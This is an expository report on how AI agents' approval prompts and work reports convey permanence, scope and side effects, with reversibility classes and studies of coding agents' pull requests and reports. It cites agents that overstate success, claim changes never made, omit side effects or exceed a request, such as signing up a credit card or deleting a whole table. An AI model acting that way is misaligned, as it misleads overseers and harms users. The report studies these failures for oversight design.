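# How plain-language summaries of AI agents' actions convey permanence, scope and side effects

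## What agents do and what their summaries must tell people

An AI agent is an AI model that uses software tools to carry out a task for a user. It may delete files, send messages, change who can open a document or spend money, and it usually takes many such steps without a person watching each one. People learn about these steps from short plain-language summaries, which they receive before or after the agent acts. How much a reader can decide from a summary depends on the information it gives about permanence (whether anyone can undo the action), scope (how much the action affects) and side effects (what else changes, and for whom).

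There is no agreed definition of an agent, but the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists common features: agents plan, decide and act with some independence, over several steps, towards a goal that the user sets. For this report, the relevant difference between an agent and a chatbot is the effect of a mistake. A user can ignore a chatbot's bad answer. But when an agent deletes a record, sends a message or completes a payment, the consequences may persist whatever it does next, as Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian argue in *Designing for Doubt* (2026).

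The model acts by writing a tool call, an exact instruction that another program carries out. The sample call in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the specification of a standard for connecting models to outside software, consists of a tool's name, `get_weather`, and one argument, the location New York. That call only retrieves the weather, but a call that empties a company's archive can look much the same. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely*, a help page for the company's Cowork agent, sorts tools into read tools, which let the agent look at content, and write tools, which let it create an invitation, delete a file or run a command. Lay summaries matter most for write tools. Anthropic also tells users not to expect to check every command, so in practice many users will have only the summary.

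### Before the action and after it

An approval prompt appears before an action and shows a lay summary, the tool call or both, with a choice to allow or refuse. A work report comes afterwards and is the agent's own account of what it did and found. *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication*, by Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues, describes twelve problems that people and agents have in understanding each other. One is conveying what the agent is about to do, which applies to the approval prompt, and another is conveying whether its work had side effects or changed the environment, which applies to the work report. In one of the paper's examples, an agent that manages storage on a server deletes files that nobody has opened for a while, including critical project documents that the user had meant to review first. Recovery is complicated, and some of the data may be permanently lost.

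Before an agent acts, the reader can refuse the action, narrow it or make a copy first. Afterwards, the reader can only repair the damage, warn the people it affects or live with it. A prompt is therefore most useful when repair is impossible. Anthropic guarantees a prompt in every mode for one kind of action, permanently deleting files. It doesn't guarantee one for messages and purchases, which it lists as hard to undo, and it advises users to switch to manual approval for them. Users who haven't switched may first learn of a purchase from the work report.

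Work reports have a particular weakness because the agent is describing its own work. Lecture slides from UT Austin include the warning that "the agent's own report is not evidence" and the advice to record the effects of each action and check the record against the world.

### One tool call, four descriptions

In an invented example, Martin asks an agent to tidy his small company's shared drive. The agent finds a folder named Old drafts and prepares a call to `delete_folder` with the folder's location and the setting `permanent: true`. Martin owns 176 of the folder's 214 files. The other 38 belong to his colleague Priya, who hasn't heard about the tidying. Clients use a link to one of the files. The setting makes the files skip the drive's bin, and the company has no other backup, so nobody can recover them once the call runs.

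The agent could describe this call in at least four ways:

1. "Tidy up old drafts."
2. "Delete the folder Old drafts."
3. "Permanently delete the folder Old drafts and the 214 files in it."
4. "Permanently delete the folder Old drafts and the 214 files in it. Nobody will be able to restore them. Priya owns 38 of the files, and a link that people outside the company use will stop working."

"Tidy up old drafts" repeats Martin's own request, so he can use it only to decide whether he still wants what he asked for a minute ago, which he does. The verb is also ambiguous, because tidying can also mean sorting files into subfolders. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, describes a scenario with a similarly ambiguous verb. A malicious insider asks an update agent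 to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent deletes the logs.

"Delete the folder Old drafts" is better. Martin can check that this is the right folder, and he can object to deleting anything at all. But he may well assume that deleted files go to the bin first, as they do on many drives, and allow the call because he thinks he could restore the folder in two clicks.

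The word "permanently" removes that assumption, and he can compare the number with what he expected. If he had a dozen stale documents in mind, seeing 214 should make him stop. He can copy the folder elsewhere before he allows the call, but he still has no reason to think of Priya or the clients. Only the longest version, at fewer than forty words, gives him the information he needs to ask Priya, delete just his own 176 files, move the folder to an archive instead, or send the clients a new link before the old one breaks.

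A reader who distrusts summaries may be able to check the tool call instead, because the Model Context Protocol recommends showing a tool's inputs to the user before the call runs, to avoid malicious or accidental data leaks. In Martin's case, the inputs are only a location and a setting. The number of files, their owners and the clients' link are facts about the drive, so the agent would have to look them up with read tools before it could write the fourth description. A program that summarises only the tool call cannot produce anything more informative than "permanently delete the folder Old drafts".

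### Permanence, scope and side effects

Permanence covers whether anyone can undo an action, who can do so, for how long and what that would take. Cloudscape Design System's *User authorized actions* (2025), interface guidance that Amazon Web Services (AWS) last updated in September 2026, includes a sample prompt telling the user that a new version of a service will go live and that they can return to the old one for 24 hours. IMDA contrasts an agent that schedules meetings, which can easily reschedule them, with one that emails people outside the organisation. It adds that some changes are hard to reverse because they create obligations, as a contract or a sale does. Computer scientists have formal classes for such cases, but for someone reading a prompt, the most useful information is often a deadline and the name of a person who can act before it.

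Scope is how many files, records, accounts or people an action reaches. The verb rarely indicates it. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian cite a type of failure catalogued by Microsoft's AI Red Team, a group that attacks the company's own systems to find faults. In this failure, a user asks an agent to "get rid of" one record, and the agent deletes the whole database table. A prompt that read "Delete customer data" would fit both deleting the record and deleting the table.

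A side effect is anything the action does beyond what the user asked for. Side effects on other people deserve the most attention, because those people will never see the prompt. Martin is deciding for Priya, but he doesn't know that unless the description mentions her.

IMDA treats scope and reversibility as factors in judging whether a task suits an agent. An organisation makes that judgement once for a whole class of tasks, but the person at the prompt needs to know the scope and reversibility of a particular action, given what is in the folder at the time.

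### False summaries and incomplete ones

A summary is faithful if the agent's actions and findings support everything in it, and complete if it includes everything the reader needs for the decision at hand. It can fail in either way, and the two failures call for different checks.

If the agent deletes the folder and then reports, "I moved 214 old drafts to the archive," the report is unfaithful, and anyone who compares it with the log of tool calls will find no move there. The report "I deleted the folder Old drafts" would match the log, but Martin still wouldn't know that the deletion affected Priya and that he owes her an apology. Bansal and colleagues describe an agent that books a flight as the user asked, and also signs the user up for a new credit card because the card brings a better deal. That agent could easily report, "Your flight is booked," which would be true but would leave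 out the credit card.

Omissions are harder to catch than false statements. A checker can test each statement in a summary against the record, but an omission leaves no statement to test, so anyone who scores summaries for accuracy alone will give "I deleted the folder Old drafts" full marks. To catch omissions, the checker needs a separate list of what the summary should include, and that list depends on the reader. If Martin and Priya had agreed on the deletion last week, and the clients had already received a new link, the third description would be complete for him.

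When an agent deletes old drafts, the summary "Tidy up old drafts" is hard to classify as either incomplete or false. It is probably best to call it incomplete, because deleting the drafts doesn't clearly contradict it, but a reader who takes "tidy up" to mean sorting will still believe something false.

Even an explanation that a company chose as a good example can leave out a side effect. IMDA reproduces a case from Tencent, the Chinese technology company, whose coding agent puts a plain-language explanation beside complicated commands and is meant to point out any side effects. The sample command makes a compressed backup of a database. The explanation correctly states what the command will do, where the copy will go, which password the user must enter and that the original database will not change. But the backup's file name contains only the date, so under a command line's usual settings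 a second backup on the same day would overwrite the first, and the explanation doesn't mention this. The omission may never matter, but it would if the first backup were the last good copy.

### What design guidance asks for

Published advice on approval prompts is surprisingly consistent. In the plainest version, published by Cloudscape Design System in August 2025, the designer should make clear before the user authorises anything whether the change is reversible, what happens if something goes wrong and what the long-term effects are. The prompt should list the affected resources by their exact names, and an action with serious, irreversible or cascading consequences should need an extra confirmation. Under the more specific 2026 update, if an irreversible action affects one named resource, the user has to type a confirmation phrase before the button works. If it affects several, a warning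 lists them. Afterwards the agent reports what it deleted, what it kept and for how long.

Its worked example is close to Martin's. A user asks an agent to remove test databases that the team has stopped using. The agent finds three with no connections in the past thirty days, although live services still point to two of them. The sample prompt lists all three databases and states that the deletion can't be undone, that it also removes the automatic backups, and that services still depend on two of the databases. This covers permanence, scope and side effects, but it doesn't identify which two databases are still needed or which services would be affected. Unless the "Learn more" link supplies this, the user has reason to worry but can't tell which database is safe to delete.

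IMDA asks organisations to require a person's approval before irreversible actions such as permanent deletion, sending communications and making payments. It says approval requests should be "contextual and digestible, while making the risk clear", with no long logs or raw data. The companion report on agents in the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) recommends matching human oversight to the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of each action, and letting the organisation that deploys an agent choose which consequential decisions the agent flags to users as they happen.

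The guidance has to balance informing people against overloading them. More detail in more prompts gives people more to read, and those who see many prompts start to approve them without looking, a habit known as approval fatigue. According to the Singapore AI Safety Institute, both Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity described approval fatigue as a core vulnerability in their responses to a US government consultation. AWS warns against sending every action to a human reviewer for this reason. It warns just as firmly against showing reviewers a proposed action without its potential consequences, because that makes the review a formality.

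None of this is evidence that such prompts work. The Cloudscape pages contain no user tests. IMDA's case studies are companies' accounts of their own practice, and Tencent's does not measure whether engineers understood the explanations better than the commands. The Singapore AI Safety Institute lists research into where these practices work in real use as a future priority.

The useful questions are empirical. When an agent turns a tool call like Martin's into a sentence, does it leave out the permanence, the 214 files or the effect on Priya? If the prompt does include those facts, do people notice them and act differently, even on the fortieth prompt of the day? And can a model supply them unasked, when most are not in the tool call, without attaching the same warning to every harmless action?

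## What makes an action irreversible, and what a short description loses

A usable definition of "irreversible" has to specify what someone would restore, who would do it and what they would have to work with, though people tend to use the word as if it described the action alone. The word matters a great deal in environmental law but still has no settled meaning there. Sunstein (2008) points out in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that every loss is irreversible in one sense, because time runs only forwards. Very few losses are irreversible in the sense that nobody could undo them, since a company that spends enough can often rebuild what it deleted.

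Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, offer a definition of this kind for agents' tool calls. They consider a call that succeeds as requested, and they judge it from the position of a "principal", the person or agent whose existing permissions and recovery tools count. Exact restoration has three requirements:

1. A full record of the earlier state exists, either in a version history that the principal can open or in a copy made beforehand.
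2. The principal can already write that state back without anyone else's help.
3. No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

Suppose an agent makes a salary spreadsheet readable by anyone with the link, and the user notices an hour later. The log still has the old list of readers and the agent can restore it, which satisfies the first two requirements. But if a stranger opened the file during that hour, the third fails, because restoring the list doesn't erase what the stranger learned.

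Disclosure is a special case because it puts information where the principal can't change or delete it, such as another person's memory or inbox. A backup doesn't help because it only protects against losing information. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, describe a supplier who receives an offer and acts on it before the agent withdraws it. The withdrawal cancels the offer but doesn't undo what the supplier did in response. They conclude that the only remedy is to control who can see an effect before it is final.

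Waghmare and Sufi therefore put any intended delivery of content to outsiders in their most severe class, even if the sender can delete the message later. But when a notification is incidental, such as an automatic email triggered by moving a meeting, they classify the call by whether someone can move the meeting back. An automatic email can disclose as much as a deliberate one, and they admit that this boundary needs clearer guidance.

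### Five classes, and four

Their scale runs from R0 to R4. The most severe effect of a call sets its class, and a call that the system doesn't recognise counts as R4.

| Class | What recovery takes | Example | Suggested policy for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because the call changes nothing | Reading rows from a database | Act |
| R1, restorable | Writing back a recorded state, with no outside observers | Committing a change in Git, a program that keeps versions of files | Act, then notify |
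| R2, compensable | A further action, at a bounded and knowable cost, that leads to an equivalent state the principal accepts | Creating a database table | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance |
| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Changing access rights | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | No remedy exists | Sending content to outsiders; destroying the only copy | Never act alone |

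The line between R1 and R2 separates restoration, which brings back the earlier state, from compensation, which leaves a difference that the principal is willing to accept, as when a customer cancels a booking and pays a fee. The difference can be trivial. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's database tests, deleting a newly created table left behind an empty internal table that the database had created for bookkeeping. The difference can also be large, so a refund button doesn't prove that a refund would repair everything. For example, a refund doesn't make up for a funeral that a customer missed because of a wrong booking.

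Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, use four classes, for a different purpose. They want to know how far an agent can still adapt when the user changes the request halfway through. In their scheme, an idempotent action leaves the world unchanged, a reversible one has an exact inverse, a compensable one has only an acceptable remedy, and an irreversible one has no remedy at a tolerable cost. The scheme comes from database research on "sagas", long transactions made of small steps that each have a compensating step. (The name "idempotent" is unfortunate. Their formal condition, that doing something twice has the same effect as doing it once, also fits permanent deletion.)

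The two schemes classify email differently. Zhai and colleagues call a sent email compensable, because the agent can send a correction, while Waghmare and Sufi would put one sent to an outsider in R4. Both classifications are defensible, since a correction fixes nearly everything if the agent gave the wrong time for lunch but nothing if it attached the salary spreadsheet. The stricter rule seems safer for approval prompts, but it puts the lunch invitation and the leaked salaries in the same class, so a reader needs to know an action's severity as well as its reversibility.

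Zhai and colleagues also argue that once a compensable action conflicts with what the user now wants, some loss is unavoidable, however well the agent plans. This follows from their definitions, so its usefulness in practice depends on whether real actions are classified correctly.

### What happened when they tried to undo things

Real actions are hard to classify. Waghmare and Sufi used AI assistance to draft their registry, which covers 536 tools on 20 servers. It puts 333 tools in R0, 115 in R4 and only 88 in the three classes between. More than half of the tools that change anything are therefore in R4, the most severe class.

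Sufi then reviewed a sample of 150 tools and rated 148 of them. Only 75 ratings matched the registry, while 67 were more severe and six were less severe. This is weak evidence for or against the registry's accuracy, because Sufi is a co-author and made 139 of the ratings by approving an AI's suggestions in batches. The sample included all 31 tools listed as restorable in the registry, and Sufi agreed with that rating for only one. Some of the disagreements came from different assumptions about who might have observed a change and who could perform the recovery, neither of which can be determined from a tool's name.

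The recovery trials are better evidence, since they measured what was restored. In one set, an agent edited a file, a second writer added a paragraph elsewhere in it, and the researchers then restored the copy saved before the agent's edit. In all four versions of the file they tried, this removed both the agent's mistake and the second writer's paragraph. A merge that compared the versions kept the new paragraph. When both edits fell on the same line, the merge stopped and left the file unchanged, which preserved the later work but didn't complete the undo.

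Undoing actions in other tools caused similar problems. In Git, when a contributor had committed work after the agent, the usual step of going back one commit removed the contributor's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place. Deleting a table the agent had created returned a database to exactly its starting state, but also destroyed a row someone had added in the meantime. A check that compared only the state before the agent's action with the state after the undo would have counted this as a perfect recovery.

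Whether closing a browser tab permanently lost unsaved text depended on the browser and the type of text field. Reopening the tab recovered text from a plain text box in the tested versions of Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. Unsaved text in a rich editor, which allows formatting, was lost in all three. "Close the tab" would accurately describe the action in all these cases, but it would omit whether the text could be recovered.

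These trials used small synthetic files, and the researchers picked cases likely to reveal problems, so the results don't show how often undo fails in practice. The later edits also came one after another, whereas real colleagues may type while the agent is restoring. Still, a few clear counterexamples are enough to show that an undo command does not guarantee recovery.

Waghmare and Sufi also replayed 2,158 recorded agent runs to see when a gate based on their classes would have asked for approval. They could trace 29 of the runs with a successful attack to a particular action. The gate would have asked for approval in all 29, while a simpler rule based on whether a tool reads or writes would have asked in 18. The 11 extra cases all depend on counting a web page fetch as a possible disclosure, which it can be, because the page's address can carry data out. Across 1,209 harmless runs, the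 gate would have asked 1,904 times and the simpler rule 1,895 times, so the classes didn't reduce the number of prompts. In a further 738 checks, the software applied its own rules as written, but this doesn't show that the rules are right.

### The labels that tools carry

Most agents don't have a registry like this, but they may have the optional labels that a tool's developer can attach under the Model Context Protocol. Model Context Protocol (2026) defines four yes-or-no "hints". A read-only tool doesn't modify its environment. A destructive tool can make destructive updates, as opposed to only adding things. An idempotent tool has no additional effect when the same call is repeated. An open-world tool can deal with an unpredictable set of outside entities, as a web search does.

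By default, software should assume that an unlabelled tool can change things, may be destructive and reaches the outside world. It should not rely on labels from untrusted servers, because a server can label a tool read-only even if the tool deletes files.

Even an accurate label is a poor guide to permanence, because "destructive" and "irreversible" are different properties. A developer could reasonably label an email tool non-destructive, since sending an email only adds a message, but nobody can unsend that message. Overwriting a document is destructive, but the user can easily undo it if the program keeps every version. The label also applies to the tool rather than to each call, so a deletion tool with a setting for skipping the bin has the same label whether the setting is on or off. A yes-or-no label also can't state the deadline for undoing an action, the number of files affected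 or the name of the colleague who owns them.

Trofimov and Novikov checked the four labels against eight capabilities that software needs to keep the outside effects of a long task consistent. The labels fully express none of them. They cannot indicate that a compensating action exists, that a tool can hold an effect back until someone confirms it, or who will see an effect before it is final. The two also examined 98,291 tools on servers they could reach through the protocol's official registry. Of these, 26.0% carried no label and only 3.1% declared a destructive operation. But one publisher supplied 45% of the tools, all of them fully labelled. Without that publisher, the unlabelled share rises to 47.2%, while the share marked destructive barely changes.

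Waghmare and Sufi converted the labels into their own classes to compare the two. Read-only tools became R0, and any other open-world tools became R4. The rest became R3 if destructive and R1 if not. Of the 481 tools with usable labels, 118 received a different class from the one in the registry, with 85 rated more severe and 33 less severe. No combination of labels can produce R2, so every tool the registry rates compensable received a different class. If a program asked for approval at R2 and above, using the labels instead of the registry would add prompts for 41 tools and remove them for 20. Ten tools that the registry rates irreversible were labelled read-only. The registry is itself a draft, so each of these differences could be an error in either the labels or the registry.

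The labels rarely affect what the user sees. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Neither Side Confirms*, traced the code of 41 open-source programs and toolkits that run agents. In 39 of them, marking a tool as destructive didn't change whether the user was asked for approval, because the program either asked regardless of the label or didn't ask at all. As of March 2026, according to Model Context Protocol, no client program displayed the labels in its approval prompts. A model writing a lay summary might use the labels, but the reader couldn't check them.

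### Measuring how much an action closes off

Neither a label nor a class indicates how much is lost: R4 covers one destroyed file and ten thousand. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, worked on this problem before language-model agents existed. Their agents learned by collecting reward in simple simulated worlds, and the researchers wanted them to finish a task without needless damage on the way. They subtracted a penalty from the reward, based on a comparison between the current state *s* and a baseline state *s′*, the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing:

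d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

The sum runs over every possible state *x*, and |S| is the number of states. R(s; x) is the reachability of *x* from *s*. It is 1 if the agent is already in *x* and 0 if the agent can never get there. Otherwise, it shrinks with the number of steps needed, unless the designer chooses to ignore distance. The penalty is therefore the average reachability that the action has taken away. Gains for some states don't offset losses for others, because the formula replaces negative differences with zero.

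For example, three files that can each be present or gone have eight possible states. With all three present, the agent can reach every state by deleting files. Permanently deleting one file makes four states unreachable, so the penalty is 4/8, or 0.5. Deleting two gives 0.75, and deleting all three gives 0.875. Moving the files to a bin that the agent can restore them from gives zero, if the penalty ignores how many steps it takes to reach a state.

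An older kind of penalty depended only on whether the agent could get back to the baseline. Any irreversible action therefore incurred the maximum penalty, whether it broke one vase or a hundred, so an agent that had to break one had no reason to spare the rest. In a test where the agent had to push a box out of its way, agents with the older penalty pushed it into a corner, where it stuck permanently. Agents with relative reachability took a slightly longer route and left the box movable. The warning "This cannot be undone" on its own has the same defect as the older penalty, because the wording is the same for one file as for 214.

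The choice of baseline also matters. In another test, a dish of sushi moved along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer. With the starting state as the baseline, relative reachability led the agent to take the dish off the belt, because the customer eating it would have been an irreversible change. The whole-file restore that wiped out a second writer's paragraph had the same flaw, since it also treated the starting state as the correct one.

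Krakovna and colleagues accept that some tasks require irreversible effects, such as breaking eggs to make an omelette, so they weigh the penalty for these effects against the reward for the task. They acknowledge that the exact calculation is impractical beyond small grid worlds, and that it values all states equally although people care much more about keeping some options than others. Counting states also gives odd results for folders. On a drive with 214 files, permanently deleting one removes half of the possible states, so deleting all 214 can't double the penalty. A person would learn more from the number of files and a note of which ones matter. But the underlying comparison of what people could do before the action with what they can do after it is a good test of what a description should contain.

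### Why permanence changes the decision

Suppose there is a 5% chance that a user will need some old files again, and that being without them would cost $2,000. Deleting them permanently has an expected cost of $100. If the agent archives them instead and restoring them would cost $10, the expected cost is 50 cents plus storage. Archiving is therefore cheaper unless storage costs at least $99.50. Either way, the files disappear from view and the user's request looks complete.

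These (invented) numbers assume that the user makes one choice and sticks to it. Keeping the files also lets the user decide later, knowing more. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, analysed this advantage for land that someone might develop, and Claude Henry did so independently in the same year. The OECD's chapter on their idea, *Quasi-option value*, gives three conditions for it to apply: the future benefits are uncertain, one of the choices is irreversible, and waiting brings information.

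Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out a version with two periods. In the first, the owner either develops the land, which is final, or waits. At the start of the second, the owner learns what each use is worth and picks the better one. Someone who ignores the chance to learn would compare the two averages now and commit to the higher. The option value is the difference between these two ways of deciding. With files in place of land, it is:

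option value = E[max(keep, delete)] − max(E[keep], E[delete])

E stands for expected value. The result can't be negative, because choosing after the uncertainty is resolved is at least as good, on average, as choosing before. It also doesn't depend on the user being risk-averse.

The option to wait can change the decision. Suppose that deleting the files would save $120 in future storage. Keeping them is worth $1,990 if the user turns out to need them ($2,000 less the $10 restore) and nothing otherwise, so $99.50 on average. If the user must decide now, deleting is better by $20.50. But suppose the user can wait a month and find out whether the files matter. In the 5% of cases where they do, the user keeps them and gains $1,990. In the other 95%, the user deletes them and saves $120. The average is $213.50, so being able to wait is worth $93.50 more than deleting now. The user should wait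 unless the extra month of storage costs more than that.

The whole $93.50 depends on learning something. A bin that empties after thirty days is little help to someone who won't look for the files until the tax return is due, so "You can restore this for 30 days" is useful only to a reader who can tell whether thirty days is long enough. The expected loss can also be too small to justify a warning. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance of needing a temporary file worth $20, deleting it costs two cents on average, which is less than the value of the time it takes to read a warning. An irreversible action deserves attention when the loss could be substantial and the reader might learn something by waiting or asking.

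### One sentence, two actions

Suppose an approval prompt reads, "Remove the old drafts from the shared drive." This is true whether the agent is about to archive the files or permanently delete them. Readers see the same words in both cases, so however careful they are, they can't approve one action more often than the other. If 90% of them click "allow", 90% of the archivings and 90% of the permanent deletions go ahead. More careful readers might allow only 40%, but the rate would still be the same for both actions.

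If archiving should be allowed and deletion refused, and the two are equally common, readers who approve both at the same rate will be right half the time, whatever that rate is. At a 90% approval rate, they judge 90% of archivings and 10% of deletions correctly. At 40%, they judge 40% of archivings and 60% of deletions correctly.

We can also put a dollar value on the missing word. Suppose a tidy drive is worth $5 to the user. Ignoring storage, archiving is then worth $4.50 after subtracting its expected cost of 50 cents, and permanent deletion is worth minus $95. If one in ten prompts with this wording is a deletion, approving all ten loses $54.50 on average, so the user's best choice is to refuse them all and gain nothing. If the prompt distinguished the two actions, the user could approve only the nine archivings and gain $40.50. If only one prompt in a hundred is a deletion, the user's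 best choice is to approve everything, and the distinction is worth the $95 that the one deletion would have cost. Like option value, the value of the distinction is the average payoff from the best choices made with the information, minus the payoff from the best single choice made without it.

The argument depends on the agent using the same sentence for both actions and on the reader having no other information. If the agent always wrote "permanently" when it meant that, a reader who knew the habit could learn something from the word's absence. A reader would also have other information if they opened the tool call, knew that this drive keeps deleted files for a month, or had noticed that the agent usually archives on Fridays. The claim is also about rates over many prompts. One distracted reader may approve an archiving and refuse a deletion by luck, but in the long run such luck will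 favour neither action.

Adding the word won't necessarily help. A prompt that distinguishes the two actions lets people respond differently to each, but they may still click "allow" on both.

The same reasoning applies to the model that writes the sentence. Trofimov and Novikov apply it to software, where a program that can't distinguish a safe sequence of events from a harmful one needs more evidence from the tool. The same deletion call can run on a drive with nightly backups or on one with none, so a model given only the call and the tool's labels has no basis for promising recovery or ruling it out. If it can't check the drive or consult anyone, it can still write that the drive's backup status is unknown, and the reader can act on that.

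## Comparing agents' descriptions with what they did

Researchers can find out what agents' descriptions leave out by comparing many of them with records of what the agents did. Most of this research concerns programming, because a change to code leaves an exact record. A coding agent often submits its work as a pull request, a proposal to merge a change into a shared project, with a title and description for the project's maintainers. The description works much like an approval prompt, because the shared code does not change until a maintainer accepts the request.

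### Descriptions of code changes

Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, examined 23,247 pull requests by five coding agents. That is too many to read, so they scored each one with a formula:

score = 0.3 × scope + 0.4 × file types + 0.3 × task type

The scope term measures whether the length of the description suits the amount of code changed. The file-type term measures whether the agent changed the kinds of file that the description mentions, such as tests. The task-type term measures whether the wording fits the request's label, such as "bug fix". Scores run from 0 to 1, and anything below 0.61 counts as a clear mismatch. For example, if a description mentions new tests but the agent changed no test files, it would score 0.45 with full marks for task type and half marks for scope.

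By this measure, 406 descriptions (1.7%) clearly mismatched the code. The rate was 8.7% for GitHub Copilot and 0.4% for Devin.

The true rate is probably higher. Two of the researchers also judged 600 pull requests by hand, and the formula caught only 54.8% of the descriptions they considered clearly misaligned (its recall). About a quarter of its alarms were false, which lowers the estimate. The published figures work out to 23 mismatches caught, 19 missed and eight false alarms. If mismatches were as common among all the requests the formula passed as among those it passed in the sample, the true rate would be about 4.6%. This estimate is rough because the researchers picked the 600 to cover the range of scores, so the sample doesn't represent the whole collection.

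Gong and colleagues also defined mismatches strictly, counting partly aligned descriptions as aligned. Their formula doesn't compare meanings. If the code permanently deleted inactive accounts but the description said it archived them, the length, file types and task type could all still fit.

The researchers classified 432 partly or clearly misaligned descriptions by hand, by type of mismatch. Of these, 45.4% claimed changes that the agent never made, 22.0% understated the scope of the change and 18.8% contained placeholder text. Many of the claims about changes that were never made probably come from unfinished work. The researchers advise reviewers to check that the change isn't empty and to look for phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it". Understated scope, the category closest to omission, was the main problem for Cursor (52.8%) and Devin (41.0%). These shares may not hold for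 mismatches in general, because many of the 432 came from requests that the formula had flagged, and the formula should detect an empty change more easily than a missing sentence.

Maintainers accepted 28.3% of the clearly mismatched requests and 80.0% of the others. The gap persisted after the researchers controlled for the size of the change, the type of task and the agent. This may be because maintainers notice and distrust bad descriptions, but they would also refuse an empty change however well the agent described it.

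### Claims in work reports

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examines what agents tell developers after working. It uses SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents. The developers had chosen to log their sessions and worked on public projects, so they may not be typical.

The researchers drew 500 sessions at random and took one report from each session that had one. After they removed reports that were out of scope or impossible to settle, 435 remained. One researcher compared the claims in each report with the earlier conversation and the records of tool use, and another checked the result. They called a claim unfaithful if the records contradicted it or if it went beyond what the records could support. A missing test alone didn't make a claim unfaithful. Of the 435 reports, 162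 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 57 contained three or more.

The categories come from a separate set of 339 claims. A user had challenged each claim, and the agent had then admitted it was wrong or unsupported.

| Category | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | An agent reported "Done" after sending its changes to the wrong repository |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | An agent added four to-do files to an existing six and reported a total of 14 |
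| Faulty explanations | 12.4% | An agent presented one possible cause of silent audio as the established cause |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | An agent reported that a fix was in a pull request that had merged before the fix existed |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some claims fall into several categories. The agent that reported "Done" did merge the changes, and 225 tests had passed. Anyone who checked only the tests would have believed the report.

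Because this set depends on users' challenges, it favours errors that users can notice. A user can dispute "Done" after finding that the pull request hasn't changed. If a report is true but incomplete, there is no false statement to dispute, and the user may not learn the missing fact until much later.

Resolving a challenged claim took an average of 4.3 more user turns and 12.71 minutes of recorded running time for the agent and its tools, which excludes the time the user spent reading and thinking. The medians were lower, at three turns and 5.57 minutes, because a few cases took much longer. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40.28% of their messages in these cases, compared with 17.90% of randomly chosen messages from other sessions, though broken software could explain part of the difference.

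Yang and colleagues then built FaithDetector, which uses the model GPT-6 Astra to pick out the checkable claims in a report and compare each with the records, using the four categories as a guide. On 2,356 claims that they had labelled by hand, it found 86.98% of the unfaithful ones, and 90.93% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When they just asked the same model to find unfaithful claims, it found 59.71%, and 78.75% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. One report said that a list had "infinite scroll" when it had a "Load more" button. FaithDetector flagged this error, which the simpler request had missed.

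FaithDetector achieved a macro-F1 of 93.06%, the average of its F1 scores on unfaithful claims (88.91%) and faithful claims (97.21%). An F1 score is the harmonic mean of the share of cases caught and the share of alarms that are correct. The 88.91% is more relevant to someone who wants to catch unfaithful claims, but it may be too high, since the researchers warn that their labels could share errors with the detector.

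FaithDetector also checks only the claims that a report makes, so it can't catch omissions. The researchers recognise that rewarding an agent during training only for avoiding false claims would encourage it to leave things out. They suggest comparing overstated, accurate and overly cautious reports of the same work, and scoring the reports separately from the work.

### Why one rate is 1.7% and the other 37%

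Suppose an agent edits the login code and writes "Fixed the login bug", but the bug is still there. The formula for pull requests would probably score this well, because the agent did change the login code and the wording suits a bug fix. In the study of work reports, the same sentence would count as unfaithful if the records showed that the bug remained. Pull request descriptions mainly cover what changed in the code, while work reports also tend to include claims about whether the change works, which are harder to get right.

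The studies also use different thresholds for counting a mismatch. A pull request gets one score for its whole description, and a partial mismatch doesn't count, whereas a work report counts as unfaithful if even one claim fails. If a report makes six claims and each independently has an 8% chance of being unfaithful, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.92⁶, or about 39%. Real errors probably cluster, so this calculation is only an illustration. These studies therefore don't show that 37% of what agents report is false, or that 98% of their descriptions are accurate.

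Neither study separately counts errors about permanence or effects on other people. Yang and colleagues divide their four categories into eleven subtypes, none of which covers either. Some of their cases could well affect others, such as a report that a service was "deployed and healthy" when the old version was still running, but they classify that case by the mistaken evidence rather than by its effect on others. The pull request study uses "scope understated" for descriptions that leave out parts of the code change, regardless of how many people the change affects.

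Changes made by coding agents are also relatively easy to undo. Version control lets developers restore most earlier files, and they can reject a pull request before it changes the shared code. An agent that manages a mailbox or a shared drive would have more permanent actions to report. Measuring what its reports omit would require a list of the relevant facts about each action, such as whether a backup exists and who else uses the files.

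### What similarity scores overlook

Ogenrwot and Businge (2026) reached a more favourable result in *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code*, which compared descriptions with code changes in 24,014 merged pull requests by agents and 5,081 by people. One of their measures uses CodeBERT, a model that turns text or code into a list of numbers called an embedding. Texts with related meanings should get similar lists. The median cosine similarity, which is near 1 when two lists are similar, was 0.9375 for agents and 0.9347 for people, so agents' descriptions seemed at least as close to the code as people's.

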